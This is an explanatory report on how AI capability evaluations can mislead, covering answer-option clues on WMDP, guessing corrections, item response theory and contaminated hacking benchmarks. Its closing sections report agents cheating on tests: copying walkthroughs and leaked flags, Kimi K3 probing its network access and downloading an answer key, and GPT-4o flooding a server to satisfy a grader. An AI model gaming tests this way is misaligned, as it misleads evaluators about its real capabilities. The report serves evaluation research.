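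Hiding the other options does not remove every clue, because an answer that repeats a word from the question may still seem more probable for that reason alone.

### What happened when researchers filtered out the biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They stopped increasing the amount of training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the biology part of WMDP. Always choosing the longest option would score only a few points less, so they could hardly use the full test to tell a model that knew some biology from one that knew none.

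The training data for the filtered models went through either a strong or a weak filter, both based on a list of 6,178 technical terms from biology papers. The strong filter discarded any document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8–9% of the documents. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a second program checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Neither filter noticeably reduced the models' general abilities.

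| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

(The strongly filtered model's scores on the two subsets imply 39.3% overall, so one of its three figures is probably slightly wrong.)

The strong filter lowered the score by 24.2 points on the shortcut questions (about 98 fewer correct answers) and by 8.5 points on the robust ones (about 74 fewer). The shortcut questions make up less than a third of the test but account for more than half of the drop.

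This result seems at first to be the opposite of what we should expect. If models answered the shortcut questions purely from clues such as length, removing biology from the training data should have had little effect on their scores for those questions, and scores should have dropped more on the robust questions, which depend more on knowledge.

One explanation is that the shortcut questions also draw on biology. A model can answer a question from knowledge even if the question contains a clue. Using a clue may also require some biology, for instance to recognize that one option sounds more like a real finding than the others. The models that identified the shortcut questions were also much larger than the ones in this experiment, which may have missed many of the same clues. Under this explanation, the unfiltered model answered many of the 405 questions using knowledge that the filter removed.

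Another explanation is that the robust questions are harder, so the score on them had less room to fall. The unfiltered model scored 18.2 points above chance on the robust questions, compared with 48.3 points on the shortcut ones. As a share of these margins, the strong filter had almost the same effect on both subsets, removing 47% of the margin on the robust questions and 50% on the shortcut ones.

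The weak filter does not fit this pattern. It removed 51% of the margin on the robust questions but only 34% on the shortcut ones, as one might expect if clues kept the score up after some of the knowledge was gone. But each result comes from a single trained model, and the difference between the two filters on the shortcut questions is only about 31 questions.

Measuring from 25% also assumes that a model with no knowledge would guess at random, which is least likely on the 405 questions. A model that knew none of the biology might still score 40% or 50% on them by using clues in the answer options. If so, the strongly filtered model's 49% could come entirely from those clues, and the filter could have removed all of the relevant knowledge instead of half.

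O'Brien and colleagues checked a third possibility, that the filter removed practice at multiple-choice questions along with the biology, and found little sign of it.

We can't tell from the experiment how much each explanation contributes. The strongest result is the 8.5-point drop on the robust questions, which is more than three times its standard error. The filter removed some knowledge, or at least something that helps with questions that one or more of three larger models could not answer from the options alone.

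### Judging a safeguard by its WMDP score

WMDP was designed partly to test safeguards. A researcher applies a safeguard and measures how far the model's score falls. The clues in the answer options make the size of that drop hard to interpret.

On the full multiple-choice test, the strongly filtered model kept more than half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance, which suggests that the filter left a good deal of knowledge in place. When the program scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, while the unfiltered model scored 36%, which suggests that the filter left almost none. The filter's actual effect may lie between these two results, since the second format could be too hard for a model with only faint knowledge to beat chance. A researcher who ran only the multiple-choice version would have underestimated how much knowledge the filter removed,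 unless that difficulty explains the entire difference.

The choice of questions can also change which safeguard looks better. The strong filter does about a point better than the weak one on the full test but about a point worse on the robust questions. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, so the WMDP results are not a good reason to prefer either filter.

The format also affected O'Brien and colleagues' comparison of filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a fully trained model's internal processing of harmful topics. Circuit breaking produced slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, while filtering produced slightly lower scores when the program scored answers separately.

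A very low score after unlearning can be a sign that a model lost more than hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues' unlearning method cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, and Yi-34B's from 76.3% to 30.9%, on an early version of WMDP with 4,157 questions. A model that only lacked the knowledge could still have used clues in the answer options, and choosing by option length alone would score 46% on the final version. So unless these two models had never used such clues, the method removed more than knowledge, and it may have disrupted their handling of anything that resembled the topic. When Li and colleagues attacked the altered Yi-34B to make it reveal an answer, it produced gibberish.

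The distinction matters because disrupted knowledge may come back. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, without trying to teach them biology. The effect of circuit breaking, which had produced the lowest multiple-choice scores, soon wore off, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

Scores can also rise when a model is trained on falsehoods. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to include false information, then added the rewritten papers to the training data of filtered models. They hoped to make these models even less knowledgeable, but the scores often went up. They suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to exploit clues in the questions. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting, which would make the result less surprising.

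Similar doubts apply to tests of whether an attacker can undo a safeguard. One attack that directly altered the filtered models' internal activity worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the program scored each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the attack may have exploited general tactics for multiple-choice tests. An evaluator who saw only the multiple-choice result might have concluded that the models already had the dangerous knowledge before the attack.

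A researcher can guard against these errors by reporting the shortcut and robust questions separately, adding the version without visible alternatives, and comparing scores with the longest-option rule's score as well as with the 25% expected from guessing. Even then, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, a lower WMDP score does not demonstrate that a dangerous capability is completely or robustly gone. WMDP measures what a model can answer from memory, and an attacker may be able to supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues used a model to write a separate test of 1,000 questions, telling it to avoid making the right answer the longest. The filtered models did well on this test when given a passage containing the answer.

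## Separating knowledge from clues in a multiple-choice score

A model that scores 80% on a multiple-choice test probably knows fewer than 80% of the answers, because it also gets some right by luck or by using clues. How many fewer depends on how often it succeeds on questions it can't answer from knowledge. Random guessing would give 25% with four options, but models' scores on WMDP when they see only the answer choices suggest that the real rate can be far higher. However, a model may also use knowledge to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it may stop relying on clues once it can read the question.

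### What success without the question shows

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open-weight models on choices-only versions of three general benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, many at college level) and HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a passage). They compared each result with a majority baseline, the score from always choosing the most frequently correct letter, which is close to 25% with four options.

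The models clearly beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases. LLaMA-2 70B had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, which was 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed which answers were right.

Balepur and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the tests. A model that had done so could give the right letter even when the options contained no useful information. They showed the models each question with four copies of the right answer, with four blank options, or with no options at all. Accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and only slightly. This check would miss a model that had trained on the same questions with the options in another order.

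The study also tested whether models could identify the correct option from its wording alone. Without the question, the models did worse on ARC and MMLU when they judged one option at a time than when they saw all four together. So at least part of their success without the question came from comparing the options.

The researchers also asked each model to guess the missing question from the options and then answer its own question. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as the plain choices-only test. The researchers read 50 cases in which LLaMA-2 had reached the right answer on ARC this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 18 of those 43 questions (42%) meant the same as the real one. In a matching sample of wrong answers, none of the invented questions meant the same as the real one.

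A model that works out the question from the options and then answers it from knowledge has not used a shortcut, because answering takes the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Sometimes a model can answer from knowledge without working out the question. Suppose the options are "Whales breathe through gills", "Whales lay eggs", "Whales feed their young on milk" and "Whales are fish". Anyone who knows about whales can see that only the third is true.

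*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* examined how newer models answer when they see only the choices, by reading the reasoning they write before they answer. All 12 models beat chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers sorted 180 pieces of choices-only reasoning from three of the models by strategy. Some relied on shallow cues, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. More often the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones, looked for patterns, or guessed the question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered incorrectly.

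On ARC, shallow cues were associated with wrong answers, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests they were not the main source of the models' success. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer. The researchers treat the reasoning as only "soft evidence", even though it passed three checks. In one check, they planted oddities such as a duplicated option to see whether the models would mention them or change their answers.

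The same paper also shows how to test what an item measures. One ARC question asks which of these could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model switched to the glass bottle, so it had got the original item right by picking the odd one out, without using chemistry.

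### Do models rely on the options when they can read the question?

Choices-only tests measure how well a model can use clues in the answer choices when it can't see the question. The reasoning study even prompted the models to use "any strategy necessary". A model that sees the question and knows the answer doesn't need those clues.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models rely on choices-only shortcuts when they can see both the question and the options. They used a contrast set, a collection of closely related items with different right answers, on which a model that used only the options would do badly. Its 820 questions came from six commonsense datasets on which models can score well without seeing the question. None of the 12 models tested appeared to rely on the shortcuts, and the researchers concluded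 that such shortcuts alone don't explain high leaderboard rankings.

That is good evidence about commonsense questions, most of which the models could presumably answer, but weaker evidence about questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where clues would be most useful. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark included in the reasoning study, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command-R scored nearly as well without the question as with it when they answered without reasoning first. Much of their ordinary score could therefore have come from the options. When the models reasoned first, seeing the question helped them noticeably more.

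The 2026 paper *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* also argues that a model's decision can depend more on the options than on its understanding of the question. It proposes scoring a model by how much the question changes the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so that an option's appeal without the question doesn't count toward the score.

The largest comparison suggests that it matters when a model sees the answer options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and economics. They varied whether a model saw the options at all, and whether it saw them before or after it reasoned.

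When models reasoned before seeing the options and then had to pick one immediately, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they could answer without options. When models with more than about 50 billion parameters could reason with the options in front of them, they scored 30 to 40 points higher than when they had to write their own answers. The gap was larger for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering.

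One innocent explanation is that a model works out an approximate answer and picks the nearest option. Raman and colleagues found this in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. Options also allow a model to work backwards. Someone who can't solve an equation can still try each of the four listed values to see which one fits. That takes some mathematics, but less than the question was meant to require, and real problems rarely come with four candidate solutions.

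Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in each question with a statement that no other option was correct. This statement replaced the right answer in a quarter of four-option questions. Most models' scores fell, by 2 to 15 points, when the models reasoned about the question first and then about the altered options. However, the change introduced its own distortion, as reasoning models shown only the options chose the new statement 56% of the time, apparently because they treated the question as a trick.

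### Measuring what the options add

Raman and colleagues measure the effect of the options with a quantity they call exploitation:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

Here A_MC is the share of questions the model gets right when it sees the options and reasons about them. A_FT is the share it gets right in free text, when it sees only the question and writes its own answer. Each question has k options, so random guessing succeeds 1/k of the time.

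E is the model's multiple-choice score minus the score it would get if it got the same questions right as it does without options and guessed at random on the rest. Suppose a model scores 80% with four options and 60% without options. If it guessed on the other 40%, it would get a quarter of those right and score 70% in total, so E is 10 points. The formula gives the same result: (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.10.

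More recently, *From Small to Large* (2026) tested models on 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks, with and without the answer options. Without the options, their average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. If every question had four options, guessing would account for about 12 points of that drop, leaving an E of about 19 points.

Not all of E comes from clues. Recognising a right answer is easier than producing one, for models as for people, but recognising it still requires some knowledge. Strict grading also raises E by lowering A_FT, even if the options contain no clues. For example, Raman and colleagues' program compared each free-text answer with the answer key, and it could mark a number wrong because the model had given more digits than its accuracy justified.

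E also has a ceiling, which is lower for models with higher free-text scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% in free text. Lucky guesses would raise that to 83% on four-option questions, so even a perfect multiple-choice score would give it an E of only 17 points. A model that scored 20% in free text could have an E as high as 60. Raman and colleagues found that the reasoning models with the highest E were mostly small, and they attribute this partly to the ceiling. A low E is therefore weak evidence that a strong model ignores clues.

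### Correcting a score for guessing and clues

Evaluators often have only a multiple-choice score and want to know what share of the answers the model knows. Call that share κ (the Greek letter kappa), and assume that the model gets all of those questions right. On the remaining 1 − κ, it succeeds at some rate s, whether through luck or clues. Its overall score p is then:

p = κ + (1 − κ)s

Multiplying out gives p = κ + s − κs, so p − s = κ(1 − s), and therefore:

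κ = (p − s) / (1 − s)

When s is 1/k, this is the correction for guessing that educational testers have long used. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand works of art, uses it to put questions with different numbers of options on one scale. Raman and colleagues use it to compare choices-only scores on MMLU, which has four options per question, with those on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. (The extra options were meant to make the test harder. They usually reduced choices-only success but did not eliminate it.)

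The result depends heavily on s:

| Score p | κ if s = 0.25 | κ if s = 0.375 | κ if s = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

With an s of 0.50, a model gets one question right without knowing the answer for every question it gets wrong. A score of 90% therefore leaves room for at most a modest error in estimating what the model knows, but a model that scores 60% might know nearly half of the answers or only a fifth, depending on s.

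Some exams apply the same correction by deducting marks. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applied several scoring rules from education to 31 models, describes this method, called negative marking. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses 1/(n − 1) points, where n is the number of options, and the candidate may decline to answer. On a four-option question, a random guess gains one point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point the rest of the time, so it averages zero. If a candidate answers every question, the average mark equals κ with s set to 1/n.

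Negative marking still rewards using clues. When a model doesn't know the answer but can use clues to pick it half the time, it gains an average of a third of a point per question (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × ⅓). Letting models decline to answer also made little difference in practice. They ranked in much the same order as under ordinary scoring, and the strong GPT-5 models rarely declined.

If a model's free-text score is a fair measure of κ, the correction and Raman and colleagues' measure fit together. Substituting κ for A_FT and κ + (1 − κ)s for A_MC gives:

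E = (1 − κ)(s − 1/k)

E is therefore the share of questions the model doesn't know, multiplied by how far it beats random guessing on them. For the model that scored 80% with options and 60% without, s is 0.50. To compare how well two models use the options, s is better than E, because the maximum possible E falls as knowledge rises.

For the medical benchmarks, the same calculation gives an s of about 0.64, meaning that the models were right on nearly two-thirds of the questions they could not answer without the options. This rate may have been higher for larger models. *From Small to Large* reports that the larger model from each provider led the smaller one by 13.4 points in free text and by 10.1 points with options. If both had an s of 0.64, the lead with options should have shrunk to about 5 points. Either the larger models made better use of the options, or the free-text test understated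 their knowledge more than it understated that of the smaller models.

### Why a choices-only score can over-correct

A choices-only score could be used to estimate s, since it comes from the same model and the same questions and reflects even clues that nobody has identified. But the choices-only test covers all the questions, including many that the model knows, whereas s is the success rate only on those it doesn't know.

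A model might know the answers to 68 of the 100 questions on a test. Shown only the answer options, it picks the right one for 38 of those 68, partly because it recognises true statements and can guess what the question was. It also uses clues in the options to pick the right one for 12 of the 32 questions it doesn't know, so its choices-only score is 50%. On the full test, it gets all 68 known questions right and the same clues give it 12 of the others, so it scores 80%.

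An evaluator who used the choices-only score as s would conclude that the model knows 60% of the answers, and one who assumed random guessing would conclude 73%. The right value of s is 12 out of 32, or 0.375, which gives the true figure of 68%. In this example, using the choices-only score underestimates the model's knowledge by more than assuming random guessing overestimates it.

Studies of how models answer without seeing the question suggest that this problem is real. A model may recall a fact about an option, or infer the question and answer it, and both work best on subjects the model knows. Nobody appears to have measured the difference directly on a test of hazardous knowledge, which would require a separate test of which answers each model knew.

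A choices-only score can also understate how much the options help a model. When the question is hidden, a model can't use clues that depend on it, such as an option that repeats a word from the question or is the only one that fits its grammar. It also can't work backwards from the options to see which one solves the problem. Raman and colleagues looked for this kind of gain by taking each model's full score and subtracting what it could get from the options alone and what it could get by reasoning before it saw them. They found an additional gain in all but one of the models they could test this way.

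An evaluator therefore can't treat the choices-only score as a safe upper limit on s. For many tests, though, it is reasonable to report κ at both s = 1/k and s equal to the choices-only score. The exact size of the correction matters less if both values lead to the same conclusion. If they don't, the evaluator needs evidence beyond the multiple-choice score to settle the question.

The formula is also too simple because it treats each question as either known or unknown, giving no credit for partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out two of the four options. *Check The Scoreboard* tried a scoring rule that gives partial credit. The model lists the options it would eliminate, and its score is the proportion of wrong options it eliminates, or zero if it eliminates the right answer. This rule changed the ranking of the models more than rewording the instructions did, so it seems to measure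 something that ordinary scoring misses.

Partial knowledge can mislead as well as help. If a wrong option reflects a common misconception, a model that half understands the subject may choose it more often than it would by chance. This makes s lower than 1/k, so even the traditional correction lowers the score too much.

### The guessing parameter in item response theory

The correction for guessing works from a single overall score and takes no account of which questions the model got right. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains a common version, which gives the probability P that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

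P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β)])

The test-taker's ability is θ (theta), and the question's difficulty is β (beta). Discrimination, α (alpha), sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The parameter c, which psychometricians call the guessing parameter, is the success rate of someone with very low ability. Besides lucky guesses, it would include success from any clue that a test-taker with no relevant knowledge could use.

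Rearranging the formula shows how c affects the estimate of ability:

θ − β = (1/α) × log[(P − c) / (1 − P)]

Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of a set of equally difficult questions, and α is 1. If c is 0.25, the model's ability relative to the questions' difficulty is log(0.35 / 0.40), or −0.13 logits (log-odds). If c is 0.50, it is log(0.10 / 0.40), or −1.39 logits. The model's answers are the same in both cases, and the estimates differ only because c, the assumed score of someone with no knowledge, differs.

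The two results match the row for a score of 60% in the table above. Odds of 0.35 to 0.40 are equivalent to a probability of 47%, and odds of 0.10 to 0.40 are equivalent to a probability of 20%. When all questions are equally difficult, item response theory applies the same correction as the formula for κ but expresses the result on a different scale.

With enough test-takers, psychometricians can estimate c for each question from the results of the weakest candidates. AI evaluators usually have too few models for that, so they tend to fix c in advance. Even Kearns, who had results for 4,395 models, set it to one divided by the number of options. Using a single c per question also assumes that every model benefits equally from that question's clues. If stronger models are better at spotting clues, as choices-only results often suggest, no single value is right for all of them.

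### How *FUSE* sets the guessing rate

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply item response theory to dangerous capabilities. Their framework measures a model's knowledge of a hazardous field, its resistance to attempts to extract that knowledge, and the usability of its answers when it complies. To measure knowledge, they gave 12 commercial models 3,773 four-option questions, 1,938 on biology and 1,835 on chemistry. They fixed c at 0.25 for every question, and α at 1 because 12 models are far too few to estimate a separate slope for each question.

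A value of 0.25 is right if a model without the relevant knowledge would do no better than chance. That depends on how carefully clues were removed from the questions. Jin and colleagues took the questions from two science benchmarks, SciKnowEval and GPQA, and from a Chinese college-entrance exam. They classified them by topic and by how closely they relate to hazards, but describe no choices-only test or other check for clues in the options. They also state that they did not check this question bank for duplicates or for exposure in the models' training data. GPQA describes its questions as "Google-proof", meaning hard to look up, but they may still contain clues.

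The choice of 0.25 is therefore an untested assumption, although it may be close to the truth. If every model benefited equally from clues, the results would limit how wrong it could be. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest of the 12 models in chemistry, got 44.0% of those questions right, so c could average at most 0.44 on the chemistry questions, and less if GPT-3.5-Turbo knew any of the answers. But a stronger model could benefit more from clues and have a higher success rate on the questions it didn't know.

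The assumption makes little difference to the ranking. In biology, the models ranked almost the same by estimated ability as by percentage of right answers, and in chemistry they ranked exactly the same. The framework estimates each question's difficulty from how often the 12 models got it right, so a clue that helped all of them would mostly make the question look easier instead of making the models look more able.

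The distances between models are less certain because they depend on c. GPT-5.5 scored 79.5% in chemistry. If all the questions are treated as equally difficult, that score is 2.1 logits above GPT-3.5-Turbo's when c is 0.25 for both models, and 3.3 logits above when c is 0.40 for both. If only GPT-5.5 could use the clues, so that its c was 0.40 and the older model's was 0.25, the gap would be 1.7 logits. Jin and colleagues estimate a larger gap, 5.3 logits, because they allow for differences in difficulty. They calculated their standard errors, which range from 0.09 to 0.16 logits, by treating c as known, so those errors don't include the uncertainty about c.

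Jin and colleagues describe the knowledge score as an upper bound on what a model could recall without seeing the answer options, and they note that only 304 of the 3,773 questions concern specific hazards. They set the average of the 12 models to zero, so the score shows how a model compares with the others but not, by itself, whether it has crossed a capability threshold. A reader who wanted to know that would probably turn to the percentages of right answers, which the paper also reports, but these include the full benefit of any clues. GPT-5.5 got 79.5% of the chemistry questions right, which would mean that it knew 73% of the answers if it guessed at random on the rest, or 59% if it got half of the rest right.

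## Solving hacking tests without the intended hacking skill

An agent can pass a hacking test without the intended skill by using its tools to find the solution or to satisfy the scoring program in a way the evaluator didn't intend. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the centre's own records for such passes and found them in at least 0.3% of all runs on one hacking benchmark and 4.8% on another. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) report in *ExploitGym* that agents captured 575 flags, 206 of them without attacking the intended security flaw.

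### How an automated hacking test runs

The evaluator sets up a target, such as a web application with a known security flaw, inside an isolated environment. The agent gets a written goal, a description of the target, a command line and often the target's source code. The agent writes a command, the environment runs it and returns the output, and the agent uses that output to choose its next command. The run ends when the agent passes, gives up or reaches a limit on time or effort. Wang and colleagues allowed two hours per task, in which GPT-5.5 produced an average of about 375 responses.

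A program then decides whether the agent passed, either by checking the submitted flag or by looking for an effect on the target. *CVE-Bench* (2025) uses real flaws in web applications (a CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of known flaws). It accepts eight effects, including taking the application offline, changing its database and logging in as an administrator without permission. The scoring program repeatedly checks the target for these effects during the run.

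Suppose a task hides a flag behind a faulty login page to test whether an agent can get past the login. Someone who solved the task in a competition may have posted the flag online, where the agent can find it. Hamin and Edelman use the term "solution contamination" for cases like this, where the agent gets information during the test that improperly reveals the solution. If the agent instead passes when the login page stops working, it could overload the server without learning anything about the login. Satisfying an automatic scoring rule without doing the intended task is called grader gaming.

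Solution contamination depends on what the agent can access while it works, and grader gaming on the final check, so cutting the agent off from the internet would stop it from copying the posted flag but not from overloading the server.

### Looking up the solution

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past competitions for human hackers, and many of them have walkthroughs online. CAISI used an AI model to search for cheating in its transcripts, which record what each agent wrote and did, and people then confirmed each successful case. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 passed by using an online walkthrough and one in which o3 did. Sometimes the walkthrough contained the flag, so the agent only had to copy it. CAISI found no such cases for the other models, which included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

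These cases account for the 0.3%, which is a lower bound because the search may have missed some. It is also an average over many models, so a single model could have gained more. If GPT-5 had attempted each of the 40 tasks once, three copied solutions could have added 7.5 percentage points to its score. The number of attempts varied between models, so the real effect may have been smaller.

The 0.3% is a share of all runs, including failures, so copied solutions made up a larger share of the successes. If 20% of runs succeeded, for example, 1.5% of the successes would have been copied. Counting those as failures would lower the average score only from 20% to 19.7%.

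Solution contamination can occur without internet access. CAISI discovered that a configuration file for one Cybench task accidentally included the flag, and that agents had found it there. Tests that use old versions of real software can also leak the solution if the agent can read the project's version history, which may show how the developers later fixed the flaw.

Agents attempt to cheat far more often than they succeed. Every model in CAISI's analysis tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag from the wording of the task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. Some also edited their own copy of the target's source code to make it easier to attack, which had no effect on the real target.

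AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined attempted to cheat in its flag-based hacking tests. Common methods included searching for solutions online, attacking systems outside the exercise and probing the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not try to cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training details matter as well as capability.

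That result differs from the result of the Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic experiment described earlier, in which more capable models generally cheated more. Both results can hold if more capable agents try to cheat no more often but succeed more often. CAISI's few cases fit this explanation, since GPT-5 found flags online more often than its predecessor o3. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

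### How Kimi K3 found an answer key

In August 2026 the company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had read the solution to a task testing defensive skills instead of working it out. Frontier ran the task on AISI's evaluation software, but AISI did not conduct the test.

*A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) explains that Frontier had blocked most of the web but left a few sites open so that the agent could install software. One was GitHub, where programmers share code, which also hosted the benchmark's files, including its solutions. Kimi K3 checked which sites it could reach, downloaded the files and read the answer.

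The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) quotes Frontier's head, Yaron Singer, as saying that the lack of guardrails makes Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". The incident is some evidence that the model will take a shortcut when it finds one, but downloading public files takes little hacking skill.

A joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, which CAISI (2026) published in July, provides better evidence of Kimi K3's skill. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on browser software, Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it in an average of 20. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network in only one of ten attempts.

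Frontier's error is easy to make because agents often need to download software for their work. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao et al., 2026) routes all outside traffic through a gateway that allows only AI services and official software repositories. It also removes files that could reveal the flaw, such as crash reports and the developers' notes on the repair.

Blocking the internet completely would make an evaluation less realistic, because real attackers have access to it. CAISI counts information as contamination if it would not be available in the setting that the evaluation imitates. By that standard, an agent may look up how a type of database works but not how a previous contestant solved the same exercise. The line is harder to draw when a test uses a flaw that is already public, because real attackers also search for published attacks on known flaws.

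### Solutions that a model learned in training

An agent with no internet access and no leaked files may still have memorised a solution in training. CAISI points out that, unlike solution contamination, memorisation can't help a model trained before the solution appeared. Memorisation is also harder to spot, because a transcript shows when an agent opens a web page but may not show when the model recalls a solution.

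*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) tested how coding agents that used Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Composer 2.5 performed on security tasks. Some of their scores were too high because the agents had read leaked files in their workspace or recalled fixes the software's developers had already published.

Removing the files stops the leak but doesn't remove what the model has memorised. Some benchmarks generate a new flag for each run, which makes a posted or memorised flag useless, but the agent can still follow a posted or memorised walkthrough to get the new one. New tasks based on flaws nobody has written about prevent both lookup and recall until someone publishes the solutions.

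Perfect scores on public tests are hard to interpret for this reason. Rathod (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench in April 2026, long after many of the walkthroughs had appeared. A few months later, the same difficulty arose with ExploitBench, which has much stronger protection against grader gaming.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the agent gets a description and the developers' fix, and has to build a working attack on the unfixed version. Its score depends on how many of 16 capabilities it demonstrates, ranging from making the browser run the faulty code to arbitrary code execution (making the target run any code the attacker chooses).

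A grading program checks each capability, usually by setting a challenge that the agent can't prepare for. For example, an agent that claims it can read protected memory has to return a random number that the program has just put there. Making up a plausible number or reusing one from an earlier attempt doesn't work. But the check doesn't show whether the agent invented its method of attack or remembered it.

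In Lee and Brumley's tests in May 2026, only one of eight publicly available models achieved arbitrary code execution, and it did so on just one flaw. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released, achieved it on 18 of the 41 flaws. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had concerns about contamination, so it built a private version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently, between June and August 2026. The security company Penligent gives the scores from OpenAI's launch materials:

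| Model | Public ExploitBench | Newer private version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 11.5% |

Both models score more than 60 points lower on the newer tasks, but contamination may not explain the whole difference. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and there are only 20 of them, so each is worth five points. The scores may also measure different things, since OpenAI describes the private results as rates of arbitrary code execution, whereas the public benchmark also credits lesser capabilities. Kimi K3, for instance, scored 32% in the AISI and CAISI assessment without ever achieving arbitrary code execution. Partial credit could therefore account for some of GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5%, but not for GPT-6 Astra's perfect score, which requires every capability the benchmark credits.

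GPT-6 Astra's lead over the other model grew from 21.5 points on the public version to 27.5 on the newer tasks. The lead should have shrunk if it had come only from GPT-6 Astra having seen more of the public solutions. Part of the growth may be due to the 100% maximum score, which could have limited the lead on the public version.

During the private evaluation, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about, so it is very unlikely to have read about them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on real software with no planted flaw or predefined route, although most of the medium and hard challenges were too difficult for either model. The perfect public score therefore probably exaggerated how reliably GPT-6 Astra could exploit a new browser flaw, but the model's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol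 was real.

### Satisfying the check another way

In one CVE-Bench task that CAISI ran, the agent was supposed to exploit a flaw by sending the server a carefully constructed request that would trap it in an endless loop. The scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so OpenAI's GPT-4o was able to pass by flooding the server with random data.

An attacker can flood a server without knowing anything about its flaws, so this pass is no evidence that GPT-4o could exploit the flaw in the task. The model may have been following its instructions. The public version of CVE-Bench tells agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and it lists denial of service (making a service unavailable) among the acceptable results. CAISI used its own version, with some private tasks, so its instructions may have differed.

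Passes of this kind made up at least 4.8% of CAISI's runs on CVE-Bench, but they clustered in a few of the 15 tasks, where several models found the same loopholes. If all of these passes came from three tasks, and every task had the same number of runs, the rate on those three would be 24%. A low rate across the whole test can therefore hide a few tasks that are close to useless.

Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o passed this way. GPT-4o was the weakest of the models CAISI tested at many agent tasks, but it could use a loophole that needed only brute force. By contrast, only GPT-5 and o3 passed Cybench by finding walkthroughs. Crude loopholes can thus raise the scores of weak models as well as strong ones. This makes weak models look more dangerous than they are and, like clues in answer options, can make later gains in skill look smaller.

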